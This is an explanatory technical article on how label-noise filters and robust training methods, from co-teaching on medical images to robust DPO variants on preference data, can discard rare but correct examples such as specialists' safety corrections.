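A second theorem accounts for wrong labels by multiplying the extra error from not fitting an example by a margin: the probability that the recorded label is right minus the probability of the most likely alternative. Even if 37% of the labels on one-off pairs were wrong, the recorded pick would be right 63% of the time, for a margin of 0.26, and fitting it would still lower the expected error. But these probabilities have to take the rest of the data into account. If many similar examples support another answer, the margin can vanish, and memorizing the label can do harm.

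The theory assumes that every member of a subpopulation has the same true label, so it supports keeping a lone judgment on a kind of prompt that nobody else has judged. But in the gallstone case, the specialist and a thousand other raters judged the same pair. Under the theory, that pair is a common example with one odd label, and there is no reason to side with the specialist.

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on real images. They trained 2,000 models on random 70% samples of ImageNet and gave each image a memorization score, which is how much more accurately models classified it when it was in their training data. The images with high scores were a mix of unusual images, outliers and wrong labels. About 32% of the training images scored at least 0.3. Removing them lowered accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for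 removing the same number at random. The difference is modest, but removing the high-scoring images did more harm even though some of them were mislabelled.

They also looked for memorized training images that noticeably improved the models' accuracy on a particular test image. They found at least one for 1,462 test images, or 2.9% of the test set, and 1,298 of these were helped by only one training image. In most cases the training and test images looked alike. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) extended the tests to language tasks. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorized rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of rare features.

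Arpit and colleagues found that some training techniques make networks worse at fitting random labels without much loss of accuracy on real ones. Feldman argues that this doesn't show memorization is unnecessary, because nearly all of those networks still fitted their real training labels almost perfectly while scoring at most 78% on new images, so they must have memorized many labels. Only two techniques stopped slightly short of a perfect fit, and with those, accuracy on new images fell as the ability to fit random labels fell.

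Noise is a more serious problem for the theory. Feldman notes that standard benchmarks contain few wrong labels, mostly on unusual examples. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, warns that memorizing errors may degrade a model when the noise rate is high, and that it is unclear how far the theory applies to more typical datasets. Preference data is probably noisier than ImageNet, so the case for fitting every one-off preference pair is weaker. Errors are still hard to separate from rare correct examples, because mislabelled examples are, according to *SoK* (2023), a review of memorization research, "statistically indistinguishable" in training from useful examples of rare groups.

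### Noise treatments work best where labels are plentiful

*Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (Liu, 2021) extends Feldman's model to study how noise treatments affect rare examples. In the model, an example appears l times in the data, and each appearance gets its own noisy label. In practice, these appearances would be near-identical examples, such as several photographs of similar cats.

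One treatment, the backward form of loss correction, uses a table of error rates. Liu shows that it in effect replaces the recorded labels with a corrected mixture of labels. Suppose three raters judge a rare kind of reply as safe or harmful, and each has a 30% chance of being wrong. If two are right, a model that memorizes the raw labels gives the right answer 67% of the time, and correction raises this to 92%. If only one is right, correction lowers it from 33% to 8%. Correction amplifies whichever label most raters chose, so a specialist outvoted by two mistaken colleagues has even less influence.

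With three labels, the majority is wrong 22% of the time. With 21 labels, it is wrong only 2.6% of the time. Liu proves that correction beats memorizing the raw labels with probability at least

1 − e^(−2l(1/2 − r)²)

where r is the chance that a label is wrong and e is the base of natural logarithms. (The guarantee leaves out examples whose labels are all correct, since there is nothing to fix.) When r is 30%, this comes to 99.97% for 100 labels but only 21% for three. A companion theorem shows that when l is small, there is a substantial chance that correction makes the model worse.

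Peer loss, a method that doesn't need the error rates, has the same weakness. It subtracts the loss on a randomly mismatched example and label, which pushes the model towards confident predictions. These predictions are usually right for common examples but have a substantial chance of being wrong for rare ones. Label smoothing mixes each label with an even spread over all classes. It is safer when most of an example's few labels are wrong, because it makes the model less certain, while correction pushes the model further towards the wrong answer.

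These theorems rely on strong assumptions. Labels must have two possible values, errors on separate appearances must be independent, and a label must be more likely to be right than wrong. The model must be large enough to reproduce whatever mixture of labels it trains on. For loss correction, the developer must also know the exact error rates, which are hardest to estimate for rare examples. Liu doesn't prove anything about filters that delete suspect examples, and only conjectures that they fail in a similar way when most of an example's few labels are misleading. The paper suggests keeping such examples and collecting more labels for them.

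Liu's analysis also helps explain why developers might not notice when a treatment for noisy labels worsens performance on rare examples. Wrong labels on common examples reduce overall accuracy the most and are the easiest to repair, so repairing them can raise the overall score despite that loss.

### 10,000 comparisons

Filtering by loss can remove a much larger share of rare correct examples than of common ones. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 preference pairs, of which 200 are correct safety corrections and 9,800 are routine comparisons, and 1,470 of the routine pairs have the wrong answer marked as better. The developer removes every pair whose loss is above a threshold. This removes 80% of the wrongly labeled pairs and only 2% of the correct routine ones, but it also removes 80% of the safety corrections, because their losses are as high as those of the wrongly labeled pairs.

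| Kind of pair | Before | Removed | Kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine, correct | 8,330 | 167 | 8,163 | 98% |
| Routine, wrong | 1,470 | 1,176 | 294 | 20% |
| Safety corrections, all correct | 200 | 160 | 40 | 20% |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,503 | 8,497 | 85% |

The filter succeeds by the usual measures. It raises the share of correct labels from 85.3% to 96.5%. More than three-quarters of the pairs it removes were wrong, and it keeps 96% of all correct labels. But it keeps only 20% of the safety corrections, leaving 40.

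Because the corrections are only 2% of the data, the share of remaining labels that are correct barely depends on how many corrections the filter keeps. That share would be 96.6% if the filter had kept all 200 corrections and 96.5% if it had deleted them all.

Changing the threshold wouldn't solve the problem, because if corrections and errors have the same distribution of losses, any threshold removes the same share of each. To keep 90% of the corrections, the developer would have to keep 90% of the errors too, and at most 86.5% of the remaining labels would be correct, barely more than before filtering. A better filter would need to use more than the loss.

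Accuracy on new cases can also hide the damage. Suppose the developer tests the model on 500 carefully checked pairs with the same mix of 490 routine pairs and ten safety pairs. Before filtering, the model gets 441 routine pairs and seven safety pairs right, for an accuracy of 89.6%. After filtering, it gets 461 routine pairs but only two safety pairs right, and its accuracy rises to 92.6%. Even a developer who reports safety separately has only ten safety cases to judge by, or about two if the same filter was also applied to the test set.

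## How often do these methods discard rare correct examples?

In several published tests, filters that rank examples by loss discarded every correct example of a rare class or produced a model that scored zero on it. This mostly happened when a few classes dominated the data and the wrong labels were plausible. When the classes were closer in size, the same filters kept nearly all the correct examples and improved the model. Most of the evidence comes from medical images, where researchers can add errors to known diagnoses and count what a filter removes.

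### Skin lesions with 20% noise

In *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025) compared ten robust methods with ordinary training on seven medical image datasets. Their benchmark, LNMBench, covers three kinds of noise: wrong labels chosen at random (symmetric noise), wrong labels that depend on the image (instance-dependent noise), and mistakes already present in real records. To create instance-dependent noise, they trained a classifier on correct labels and drew each wrong label from its predictions, so an image tended to be mislabeled as something it resembled.

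One of the seven sets, DermaMNIST, has 10,015 pictures of skin lesions with seven diagnoses. According to *Multimodal Skin Lesion Classification with Swin Transformer and Clinical Metadata Fusion* (2026), 6,705 of them show ordinary moles, 142 show vascular lesions and 115 show dermatofibromas, which are benign growths. About 70% of the pictures are for training, or roughly 4,700 moles, 100 vascular lesions and 80 dermatofibromas. (LNMBench identifies the classes only by number. Their names follow from the order in *Improving Diagnostic Accuracy of Pigmented Skin Lesions With CNNs* (2025).)

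Co-teaching trains two networks that choose low-loss examples for each other. With 20% instance-dependent noise, it kept almost every correctly labelled mole, the most common class. But early in training it discarded every correctly labelled dermatofibroma and vascular lesion, the two rarest classes, and it scored zero on both.

Ma and colleagues traced this to the losses. Among moles, correct labels had much lower losses than wrong labels, as the method assumes. But in the two rarest classes, correct labels had higher losses than most of the wrong labels in the dataset.

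Removing the examples with the highest loss can discard correct labels for a rare diagnosis before wrong labels. Suppose that early in training a network has learned only how common each diagnosis is, so it gives every picture a 67% chance of being a mole, 11% of being a melanoma and 1.15% of being a dermatofibroma. A correctly labelled dermatofibroma then has a loss of 4.5, compared with 2.2 for a mole mislabelled as a melanoma and 0.4 for a dermatofibroma mislabelled as a mole.

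Co-teaching also drops enough pictures that it could lose a whole class. At 20% noise, it drops about 1,400 of the 7,008 training pictures in each epoch. The two rarest classes have only about 140 correct labels between them, so losing all of those would account for about a tenth of the pictures it drops.

Co-teaching's overall accuracy averaged 73.1% over the last five epochs, compared with 80.0% for ordinary training. The two lost classes make up 2.6% of the pictures, so they account for less than half of that gap. In the other minority classes, Co-teaching kept most of the correct labels but also many wrong ones.

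DISC, a newer method, keeps examples when the model is confident enough in their recorded labels and relabels some of the others. It also discarded every correctly labelled dermatofibroma, yet its overall accuracy was 79.5%, nearly the same as with ordinary training. DivideMix's accuracy was 66.7%, about the same as labelling every picture a mole.

CDR, which removes no examples, did better. It is designed to identify the parts of the network that matter for fitting correct labels, and it restricts how the other parts are updated. It beat ordinary training in every class and scored 82.0% overall.

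Overlap between DermaMNIST's training and test sets affects all of these scores. Abhishek, Jain and Hamarneh (2024), in *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets*, found that 641 lesions appear in both sets, in 886 images. A model can therefore gain some accuracy by recognizing lesions from the training set. This may inflate the scores, but it doesn't explain why Co-teaching dropped two whole classes.

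### Real errors in medical records

Artificial noise may not resemble the mistakes people make, so Ma and colleagues also used three datasets with real errors. One, DRTiD, contains 3,100 photographs of retinas from community screening for diabetic eye disease. Health workers graded each photograph on a five-step scale from normal to the most severe form, and experts later agreed on the correct grades. The researchers trained the models on the health workers' grades and tested them against the experts' grades.

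Co-teaching did about as well as ordinary training on the three mildest grades and failed completely on the two most severe. DISC did well only on normal eyes and scored close to zero on every other grade. In a screening programme, these failures would affect the patients who most need treatment. The filters could have caused them by discarding the severe cases, but Ma and colleagues did not measure which examples the methods kept in this experiment, only in the ones with artificial noise.

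Symmetric cross-entropy did much better. It adds a second term to the ordinary loss, with the prediction and the label swapped. In practice this term behaves like generalized cross-entropy with q = 1, which gives hard examples no extra emphasis. The ordinary term remains, so a surprising label keeps much of its influence. This method beat ordinary training on every DRTiD grade but one, apparently the most severe. (The paper numbers the grades inconsistently.)

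The table gives overall accuracy on the three datasets, averaged over the last five epochs, with the best epoch in brackets. Kaggle DR+ is a larger set of retinal photographs, and CheXpert contains chest X-rays with labels that a program extracted from radiologists' reports.

| Method | DRTiD | Kaggle DR+ | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 46.4% (61.5%) | 65.6% (70.7%) | 37.1% (43.1%) |
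| Symmetric cross-entropy | 56.0% (58.9%) | 65.9% (66.1%) | 40.5% (49.0%) |
| Co-teaching | 38.3% (48.2%) | 62.4% (62.9%) | 35.3% (37.2%) |
| DivideMix | 41.1% (53.6%) | 54.0% (67.4%) | 21.2% (33.6%) |
| DISC | 45.2% (48.2%) | 54.0% (55.2%) | 31.4% (40.2%) |
| DISC with class-specific thresholds and two other changes | 57.2% (62.6%) | 68.5% (69.2%) | 40.7% (45.0%) |

On DRTiD, ordinary training lost 15 points between its best epoch and its last ones, probably because the network memorized wrong grades. Symmetric cross-entropy had a slightly worse best epoch than ordinary training, so much of its advantage comes from avoiding that decline.

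Co-teaching also failed completely on Kaggle DR+ for every grade except normal, but its overall accuracy was only about three points below that of ordinary training.

### Thresholds for each class

DISC admits an example to its set of trusted labels when the model's confidence passes a threshold. Because models are less confident about rare classes, Ma and colleagues gave each class its own threshold, as confident learning does, but based it on the size of the class. For a class k with n_k examples, they compute

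α_k = (log n_k − log n_min) / (log n_max − log n_min)

where n_min and n_max are the sizes of the smallest and largest classes. (They also add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) The value runs from 0 for the rarest class to about 1 for the most common, and the threshold moves between two chosen bounds in proportion to it. With the class sizes of the skin dataset, melanoma, which has 1,113 pictures, gets a value of 0.56. Without the logarithms it would get 0.15, and the program would treat it almost like the rarest class. The published formula assigns the rarest class the bound named for common classes, which looks like a slip, since the aim is to make rare classes easier to admit.

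Ma and colleagues made two changes besides the thresholds. During the warm-up, they replaced a penalty on overconfident predictions with label smoothing, because the penalty delays confident predictions for rare classes. For the trusted examples, they added the swapped term from symmetric cross-entropy. The three changes together raised DISC's accuracy in the last epochs by 9 to 14 points, making it the most accurate method in those epochs on all three datasets. At the best epoch, it led only on DRTiD. DivideMix also gained 9 to 14 points in the last epochs.

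It is unclear how much the thresholds contributed, because Ma and colleagues tested the three changes together and reported the gains as overall accuracy. They call the improvements marginal and say performance on real medical noise is still limited.

### Unequal classes and one-sided errors

One LNMBench experiment nearly isolates the effect of class size. PathMNIST contains pictures of nine types of colon tissue in roughly equal numbers. With 20% instance-dependent noise, Co-teaching, DISC and CDR all beat ordinary training on every type. Ma and colleagues then removed pictures until the most common type was 100 times as common as the rarest, and ran the methods again.

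Co-teaching (87.6%) and DISC (88.2%) still had higher overall accuracy than ordinary training (82.5%), but both now did worse than ordinary training on the rare types. CDR still beat ordinary training on all nine.

Li and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Small-Loss*, ran tests on ISIC2019, a larger collection of skin pictures in which the most common diagnosis outnumbers the rarest by about 54 to 1. They trained small networks on features from large pretrained image models and changed labels to similar diagnoses, such as "melanoma" to "mole", at a noise rate of 40%. Networks trained the ordinary way recognized 53% of squamous cell carcinomas, a cancer that needs treatment, 50% of dermatofibromas and 72% of vascular lesions. Networks trained with co-teaching recognized no cases of any of the three, although their overall accuracy was 68%.

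Co-teaching's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracies on the separate classes, was 35.1%, compared with 53.6% for ordinary training. Switching to either of two other pretrained models made little difference. Ordinary training in this study gave rare classes extra weight, which may account for part of the gap. (The paper also gives two sets of class counts that don't match, but the three failed classes are the smallest in its table of results.)

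Two comparisons suggest that the failure requires both very unequal classes and errors that favour particular labels. On the same skin pictures, with 40% noise spread evenly over all the diagnoses, Co-teaching reached a balanced accuracy of 50.5%, compared with 45.4% for ordinary training. On a set of blood cells whose largest class was only about five times its smallest, Co-teaching scored 94.1% with the one-sided errors, compared with 82.3% for ordinary training. Random errors are easier to tell apart from rare classes because they more often produce labels that make no sense for the picture.

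A filter based on agreement instead of loss did not erase the rare classes. Li and Wang trained a simple classifier and kept the examples whose recorded labels matched its predictions, then repeated the process with a larger network. The final model recognized 56% of squamous cell carcinomas, 57% of dermatofibromas and 85% of vascular lesions. The first classifier gave extra weight to rare classes, which probably helped because this filter, like those based on loss, rejects labels that contradict a model.

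### Text and tables

Filters disfavour rare classes outside medical imaging too. Chibane, George and colleagues (2025), in *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples*, tested four ways of finding wrong labels on 19 datasets of text and tables. The labels came from simple rules, such as marking any film review containing the word "pleasant" as positive. As the researchers removed more of the least trusted examples, examples from the smaller classes disappeared faster than the rest.

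This seems to happen because the models are underconfident about small classes and overconfident about large ones. A calibrated model's confidence matches its accuracy, so it is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. After calibration on a separate set of examples, the detectors removed examples from small and large classes at about the same rate, and the final models had lower losses on new data. A few dozen examples were enough for calibration to help.

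In a collection of text messages, one uncalibrated detector ranked five messages as most likely to be mislabelled. All five were labelled "spam", the rarer class, and three of those labels were correct. After calibration, the detector's top five included two spam messages that the rules had labelled legitimate. The removal counts across the 19 datasets are weaker evidence because they don't separate correct labels from wrong ones. If the rules made more mistakes on small classes, a good detector should remove more examples from those classes.

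Removing suspect examples may not help the final model. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) reports an attempt to clean 870,514 records used to predict which apps Google would take down. All three of its detectors agreed on 7,598 suspect apps. Removing flagged apps never improved the model's ranking of the test apps. Removing every app flagged by at least one detector lowered the ranking score from 0.793 to about 0.770, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper attributes part of the drop to lost information, but notes that errors in the test labels may have hidden some of the benefit of cleaning.

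### When robust training helps

*Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) points out that removing suspect examples can help even when the detector is unreliable, because wrong labels often hurt more than extra data helps. Results from LNMBench support this when noise is heavy. The table shows overall accuracy with 50% instance-dependent noise.

| Dataset | Ordinary training, last five epochs | Co-teaching, last five epochs | Ordinary training, best epoch | Co-teaching, best epoch |
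|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon tissue | 56.5% | 86.5% | 76.6% | 91.9% |
| Blood cells | 63.8% | 86.2% | 75.2% | 89.3% |
| Organs in CT scans | 65.8% | 82.1% | 68.2% | 82.6% |
| Skin lesions | 55.4% | 65.7% | 69.6% | 70.1% |

Co-teaching gained 14 to 30 points on the first three datasets, depending on the dataset and the measure. On colon tissue, it kept nearly all the correct labels even though half of all labels were wrong. This is direct evidence that small-loss selection can retain a high share of correct labels when classes are balanced and the program is given the noise rate. Every method failed at 90% noise.

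The gain on skin lesions is less convincing. Co-teaching still did worse than ordinary training on most diagnoses other than moles, and the two had almost equal overall accuracy at the best epoch. Developers can't identify the best epoch without correct test labels, so Ma and colleagues also chose an epoch by accuracy on noisy validation data. Ordinary training then scored 66.5% and Co-teaching 66.2%. In this case, stopping early improved overall accuracy as much as filtering did.

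Relabelling also affects classes unevenly. Ma and colleagues compared several methods by class on skin lesions with 20% label noise. DISC corrected enough labels that nearly all the moles were labelled correctly in training, and it had the highest accuracy on moles of the methods compared. However, *Classifying Long-tailed and Label-noise Data via Disentangling and Unlearning* (2025) reports that standard correction methods become less accurate on rare classes and can introduce new errors.

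*Bounded Adjustment with Reliability-Guided Embedding for Imbalanced Learning with Noisy Labels* (2026) tests a method designed for data with both imbalanced classes and noisy labels. The method adjusts for class size and limits how much a single contradictory label can change the model. Its advantage over other methods was clearer with noisy labels than with clean ones. On Tiny ImageNet, a large set of small photographs, it still recognized few examples of the rarest classes.

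CDR and symmetric cross-entropy, which resist errors without discarding examples, helped rare classes most in LNMBench, so these results don't show that developers should leave noisy data alone. But both methods work best at low noise rates. At 50% noise on skin lesions, CDR's accuracy fell in every class, and its overall accuracy in the last epochs was only two points above ordinary training's.

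### Rare groups within a class

Separate thresholds for each class don't protect rare examples that share a label with common ones. A photograph of a waterbird on land, for instance, has the same label as the many photographs of waterbirds on water. Preference pairs have no classes, so such thresholds can't protect safety corrections either, unless the dataset records the topic or the rater.

Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023) studied groups of this kind in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Impact of Label Errors on Model Disparity Metrics*, before the medical benchmarks appeared. They first measured how label noise affects the calibration of each group's predictions under ordinary training, using data on income, employment, health insurance, credit and online comments. They reversed up to 30% of the labels at random, sorted predictions into ten bins by confidence, and averaged the gaps between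 each bin's average confidence and its accuracy.

For the same noise rate, calibration error changed on average 1.5 times as much for the smallest group as for the largest. Even 5% noise in the training labels could significantly change the results for small groups. Leaving errors in the data can therefore also harm small groups, probably because they have fewer correct labels to outweigh the wrong ones.

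They then tested whether noise-aware training reduces this sensitivity. They turned CIFAR-10 into a two-class problem, inverted some of the images to create two groups, and made one group 30% of the data. They then flipped training labels and tried DivideMix, a robust loss, and MEIDTM, which estimates a separate table of error rates for each example. The larger group's calibration stayed stable at noise rates below 25% and became more sensitive above 30%, while the smaller group's calibration was sensitive even at low noise rates.

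Adebayo and colleagues conclude that noise-aware methods work better for larger groups. This is weaker evidence than the failures on medical images because it doesn't show that the methods left the smaller group worse off than ordinary training would have. The study also didn't record which correct examples the methods discounted, and the smaller group made up 30% of the data, which is far from rare.

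*Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (2024) provides more direct evidence. It examines a way of finding minority examples when nobody has recorded the groups. A first model trains on all the data, and the method treats the examples this model misclassifies as likely minority examples. When the first model used a noise-robust loss, it misclassified true minority examples at every noise level tested. It also misclassified mislabelled majority examples, as a robust model should. As noise increased, the mislabelled examples outnumbered the true minority ones, and accuracy on the worst-served group fell sharply.

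Methods that give more weight to badly predicted groups or examples are instead vulnerable to wrong labels. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) tested one such method, Group DRO, on a dataset of waterbirds and landbirds. Its accuracy on the group it classified least accurately was 90.6% with clean labels and 52.2% with 30% random label noise.

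Reweighting can work well for rare groups when it relies on more than the loss. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) uses a small, carefully labelled set that also records each example's group, and weights the other training examples by how they affect performance on that set. When the researchers mislabelled up to 40% of those other examples, accuracy on the worst-served group fell only slightly. Most correctly labelled minority examples received more weight than majority ones, while nearly all mislabelled minority examples received weights close to zero.

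## What do noise filters remove from preference data?

Noise filters for preference data remove pairs where a model's ranking contradicts the recorded choice. The strictest filters also remove pairs where the model's ranking matches that choice but with low confidence. Some of the removed pairs are mistakes, but others are correct judgments on subjects the model handles badly, which in one well-documented case included arithmetic and translation. Most filters don't use information about who made each judgment, unlike methods that rate annotators or compare groups of them.

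### How much weight a surprising pair gets

In ordinary DPO, the pairs that the model ranks most wrongly have the most influence because the size of each training step on a pair is proportional to

σ(r(rejected) − r(chosen)) = 1 − p

where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry formula, r is the reward that DPO computes for an answer, and p is the probability that the model gives to the rater's pick. A pick with a probability of 1% has a weight of 0.99, and one with a probability of 99% has a weight of 0.01. Liang and colleagues, who developed the robust method ROPO, call this strategy aggressive, because a wrong label that contradicts the model gets nearly full weight. So does a correct one.

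Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, assumes that each pick has a chance ε of being wrong. Its label-smoothed loss is (1 − ε) times the ordinary loss for the recorded pick plus ε times the loss for the opposite pick. Each pair's weight in training is then 1 − p − ε, where p is the probability the model gives the recorded pick. With ε at 0.1, a pick with a probability of 1% still has a weight of 0.89. cDPO mainly affects pairs that the model already ranks correctly. Once p passes 90%, the weight turns negative and training lowers the model's confidence.

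Robust DPO (rDPO), which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed in 2024, adapts backward loss correction to preference pairs. Its loss is

[(1 − ε) × ℓ(recorded pick) − ε × ℓ(opposite pick)] / (1 − 2ε)

where ℓ is the ordinary DPO loss. If raters err at random with probability ε, their errors cancel out on average. The weight is 1 − p + ε/(1 − 2ε), which is the DPO weight plus a constant. When ε is 0.1, the constant is 0.125. A surprising pair goes from 0.99 to 1.12, while a pair with a p of 99% goes from 0.01 to 0.14, so unsurprising judgments gain far more in proportion. In the gallstone case, the thousand majority picks always have a combined weight of at least 125, and the specialist's pick can never exceed 1.125. The reward gap therefore keeps growing for as long as training continues.

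The constant is very sensitive to ε, rising from 0.14 at an error rate of 11% to 1.42 at 37%. A developer who assumed 37% when the true rate was 11% would make the constant ten times too large. Picks that already match the model's ranking would then count for more than half as much as the most surprising ones.

ROPO lowers the weight of surprising pairs directly. Its weight is

4α/(1 + α)² × (1 − p) × (1 + αp)

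where Liang and colleagues set α to 14 in their main experiments. The weight peaks at a p of about 46%, where the model is nearly undecided, and levels off at about a quarter of the peak as p approaches zero. A pair that the model firmly contradicts therefore keeps some influence, unless the separate filtering step removes it.

The term that ROPO adds to DPO's loss also exaggerates majority preferences. Liang and colleagues prove that with a noise rate below 50%, minimising that term alone gives a 100% probability to whichever answer most correct judgments would favour, even if those judgments would split 60–40. They keep a small share of the DPO loss partly because its softer probabilities "could potentially avoid discrimination against minorities".

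DPO-PRO, from Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, starts from q, the share of judges who prefer an answer, and trains on a pessimistic version of it. If the model favours the same answer, the method replaces q with

q − √(ρ × q × (1 − q))

where ρ sets the degree of pessimism. If the model favours the other answer, the method adds the square root instead of subtracting it. Suppose 90% of judges prefer an answer that the model also favours, and ρ is 0.1. Training then treats the vote as 80.5%, so the dissenting tenth counts for nearly twice its size. In the gallstone case, the specialist's 0.1% of the vote counts as 1.1%. However, this only works if the developer combines several judgments of the same pair. With a single recorded pick, q is 0 or 1, the square root is zero, and DPO-PRO is identical to DPO.

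The table compares the weights of a single recorded pick. The last column shows the specialist's answer's eventual chance of winning against a thousand opposing picks, if nothing else constrained the scores. Only the proportions between weights in the same row matter, because a developer can rescale all the weights in a row by changing the training step size.

| Method | Weight at p = 1% | At p = 50% | At p = 99% | Specialist's answer settles at |
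|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.1% |
| cDPO, ε = 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.40 | −0.09 | 10.1% |
| rDPO, ε = 0.1 | 1.12 | 0.63 | 0.14 | No fixed point; falls towards 0% |
| ROPO's loss, α = 14 | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.007% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 1.1%, with the votes combined |

Almost all of the 10.1% for cDPO comes from smoothing, which would give that answer a 10% chance even if every rater, including the specialist, had picked the other one.

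A robust method can also reweight parts of an answer. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue in *PORT* that a rejected answer can contain sound reasoning and a preferred one can contain errors, so their method gives each token (a word or part of a word) its own weight. PORT ranks all tokens in a training batch by the probability the model gives them, then compares the two answers position by position. If the rejected answer's token ranks far above the chosen answer's, PORT treats that position as probably noisy and reduces its weight. In their tests, PORT outperformed methods that weight whole answer pairs.

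PORT could weaken a correction at the words that need correcting. If a model is confident that the capital of Australia is Sydney, a correct pair that favours "Canberra" will probably have its widest gap at the city's name. Zhu and colleagues also prove that small adjustments of this kind reduce the distortion that noise causes in training. For ambiguous pairs, however, their proof assumes that annotators are less certain than the model. That assumption is reasonable for a tired rater but not for a specialist who knows more than the model.

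### What ROPO's filter discards

Between rounds of training, ROPO drops the 20% of pairs with the highest loss. Liang and colleagues tested this step on a dataset of Reddit post summaries in which they had randomly reversed some of the labels. Of the pairs with the highest ROPO loss, 60% had reversed labels, compared with about 34% when pairs were ranked by ordinary DPO loss. Filtering by ROPO loss would still discard many pairs whose labels had not been reversed. These make up 40% of the discarded pairs, or 8% of the whole dataset. Some of them may have been wrong from the start, since the original labels also contain errors.

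Liang and colleagues recognize that the filter can remove important prompts. In their example, the filter drops a prompt meant to reduce occupational discrimination because its label is wrong. To compensate, ROPO has the model write several new answers to each discarded prompt. It pairs each new answer with each of the two original answers, marks the original as better, and adds the pair with the lowest loss to the training data.

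This keeps the prompt but discards the original judgment. In the gallstone case, ROPO would pair one of the two original answers with one the model had just written, choosing whichever comparison the model already agreed with most. The new pair would not record that the specialist considered the reassuring answer dangerous.

The replacements seem to improve overall quality. Liang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback, a large dataset of answers scored by an AI judge. They measured how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model. With no added noise, plain DPO won 90.6% of comparisons. ROPO's loss and filter together won 89.4%, and adding the replacements raised this to 91.1%. These differences are small, but they suggest the discarded prompts had some value.

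With 40% of the labels reversed, DPO fell to 82.7%. ROPO's loss alone reached 86.3%, adding filtering raised this to 88.1%, and adding replacements lowered it to 87.7%. Most of the protection in this test therefore came from the loss, which reweights pairs but keeps all of them in the data. rDPO reached 83.2%, slightly better than DPO, and cDPO fell to 58.9%. Liang and colleagues point out that rDPO tolerates noise fully only if the developer sets ε to the true noise rate.

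### The hardest half of UltraFeedback

The largest reported gains from discarding preference data come from Selective DPO, which Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) describe in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*. They argue that some correct pairs are too hard for a given model and that training on them makes it worse. (This is a different team from Gao, Alon and Metzler, who measured the effects of preference noise.)

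They first checked whether difficulty is a stable property of a pair. They trained four models ten times each, on different samples of the data, and recorded the step after which each run reliably ranked each of 300 unseen test pairs correctly. The runs learned the pairs in much the same order. The loss on unseen pairs gave nearly the same ranking (the correlation was about 0.93) at much lower cost, so Selective DPO uses that:

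1. Split the dataset into two random halves and train a reference model on each.
2. Repeat with two new random splits, for six reference models in total.
3. For each pair, average the losses of the three reference models that did not train on it.
4. Keep the pairs with the lowest average loss, and train the final model on them from easiest to hardest.

Like confident learning, step 3 counts against one-off corrections, because the models that score them have not trained on them.

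Gao and colleagues kept the easiest half of UltraFeedback. They tested the trained models on AlpacaEval 2, in which an AI judge compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The win rate of the Mistral model rose from 12.5% with ordinary DPO to 28.9%, and that of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model rose from 15.5% to 25.3%. Selective DPO tends to produce longer answers, which AI judges often favour. After an adjustment for length, the gains were 12 and 7 percentage points. The two other main benchmarks, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, also measure general answer quality. None of these benchmarks measures whether a model has kept its rare safety corrections.

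Gao and colleagues then tested whether the hard pairs were mislabelled. They reversed the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs in Argilla-dpo-mix-7k, a smaller dataset of about 7,000 pairs. This should have helped if those labels were mostly wrong, but the model's performance still dropped when training reached the hard pairs. They conclude that label noise is not the main cause of the drop.

The experiment is good evidence that most of the hard pairs were not errors, but many of them still could have been. If 30% had the wrong label, reversing all the labels would correct that 30% and make the other 70% wrong. The smaller dataset is also cleaner. Gao and colleagues note that UltraFeedback contains known labelling errors and that hard pairs did more damage there. They tried correcting UltraFeedback's labels with a separate reward model, which raised the two win rates by only 0.6 and 0.4 points.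 That supports their conclusion if the reward model could detect the errors.

The paper includes nine pairs from the smaller dataset, three from each level of difficulty. In the three easiest, the rejected answer sounds like an excited toddler, full of giggling and bouncing, so ranking them takes little training. The middle three come from around the 60% mark, where performance began to decline, and all have correct labels. One asks for the sum of an eight-digit number and a fifteen-digit number, and the chosen answer is right. Another asks for a translation from Japanese into Filipino. Two of the three hardest pairs have wrong labels. Nine examples can't establish proportions, but they suggest that a filter has to go through correct, demanding pairs before it reaches most of the mislabeled ones.

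Filtering can lower a model's mathematics scores. The Mistral model that gained 16 points on AlpacaEval 2 scored 14.5% on GSM8K, a test of school-level word problems, compared with 30.4% after ordinary DPO. The Llama model fell from 54.8% to 48.8%, and two other models fell by about one and two points. Gao and colleagues say Mistral's score dropped because the filter had removed difficult examples, which often involve mathematics, and because the model often gave the right answer in a conversational style that doesn't count as correct on the test. Keeping 60% of the data instead of 50% brought Mistral's score back up to 28.6%.

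This is the closest these experiments come to measuring the loss of one kind of signal. A developer who looked only at AlpacaEval 2 would have seen the Mistral model's win rate more than double and missed that its mathematics score halved. The comparison with safety is imperfect, since part of the drop came from format and mathematics is not especially rare in the data. But judging whether a large gallstone needs surgery also takes knowledge that a small model may lack, and pairs that depend on it would tend to fall in the half that the filter removes.

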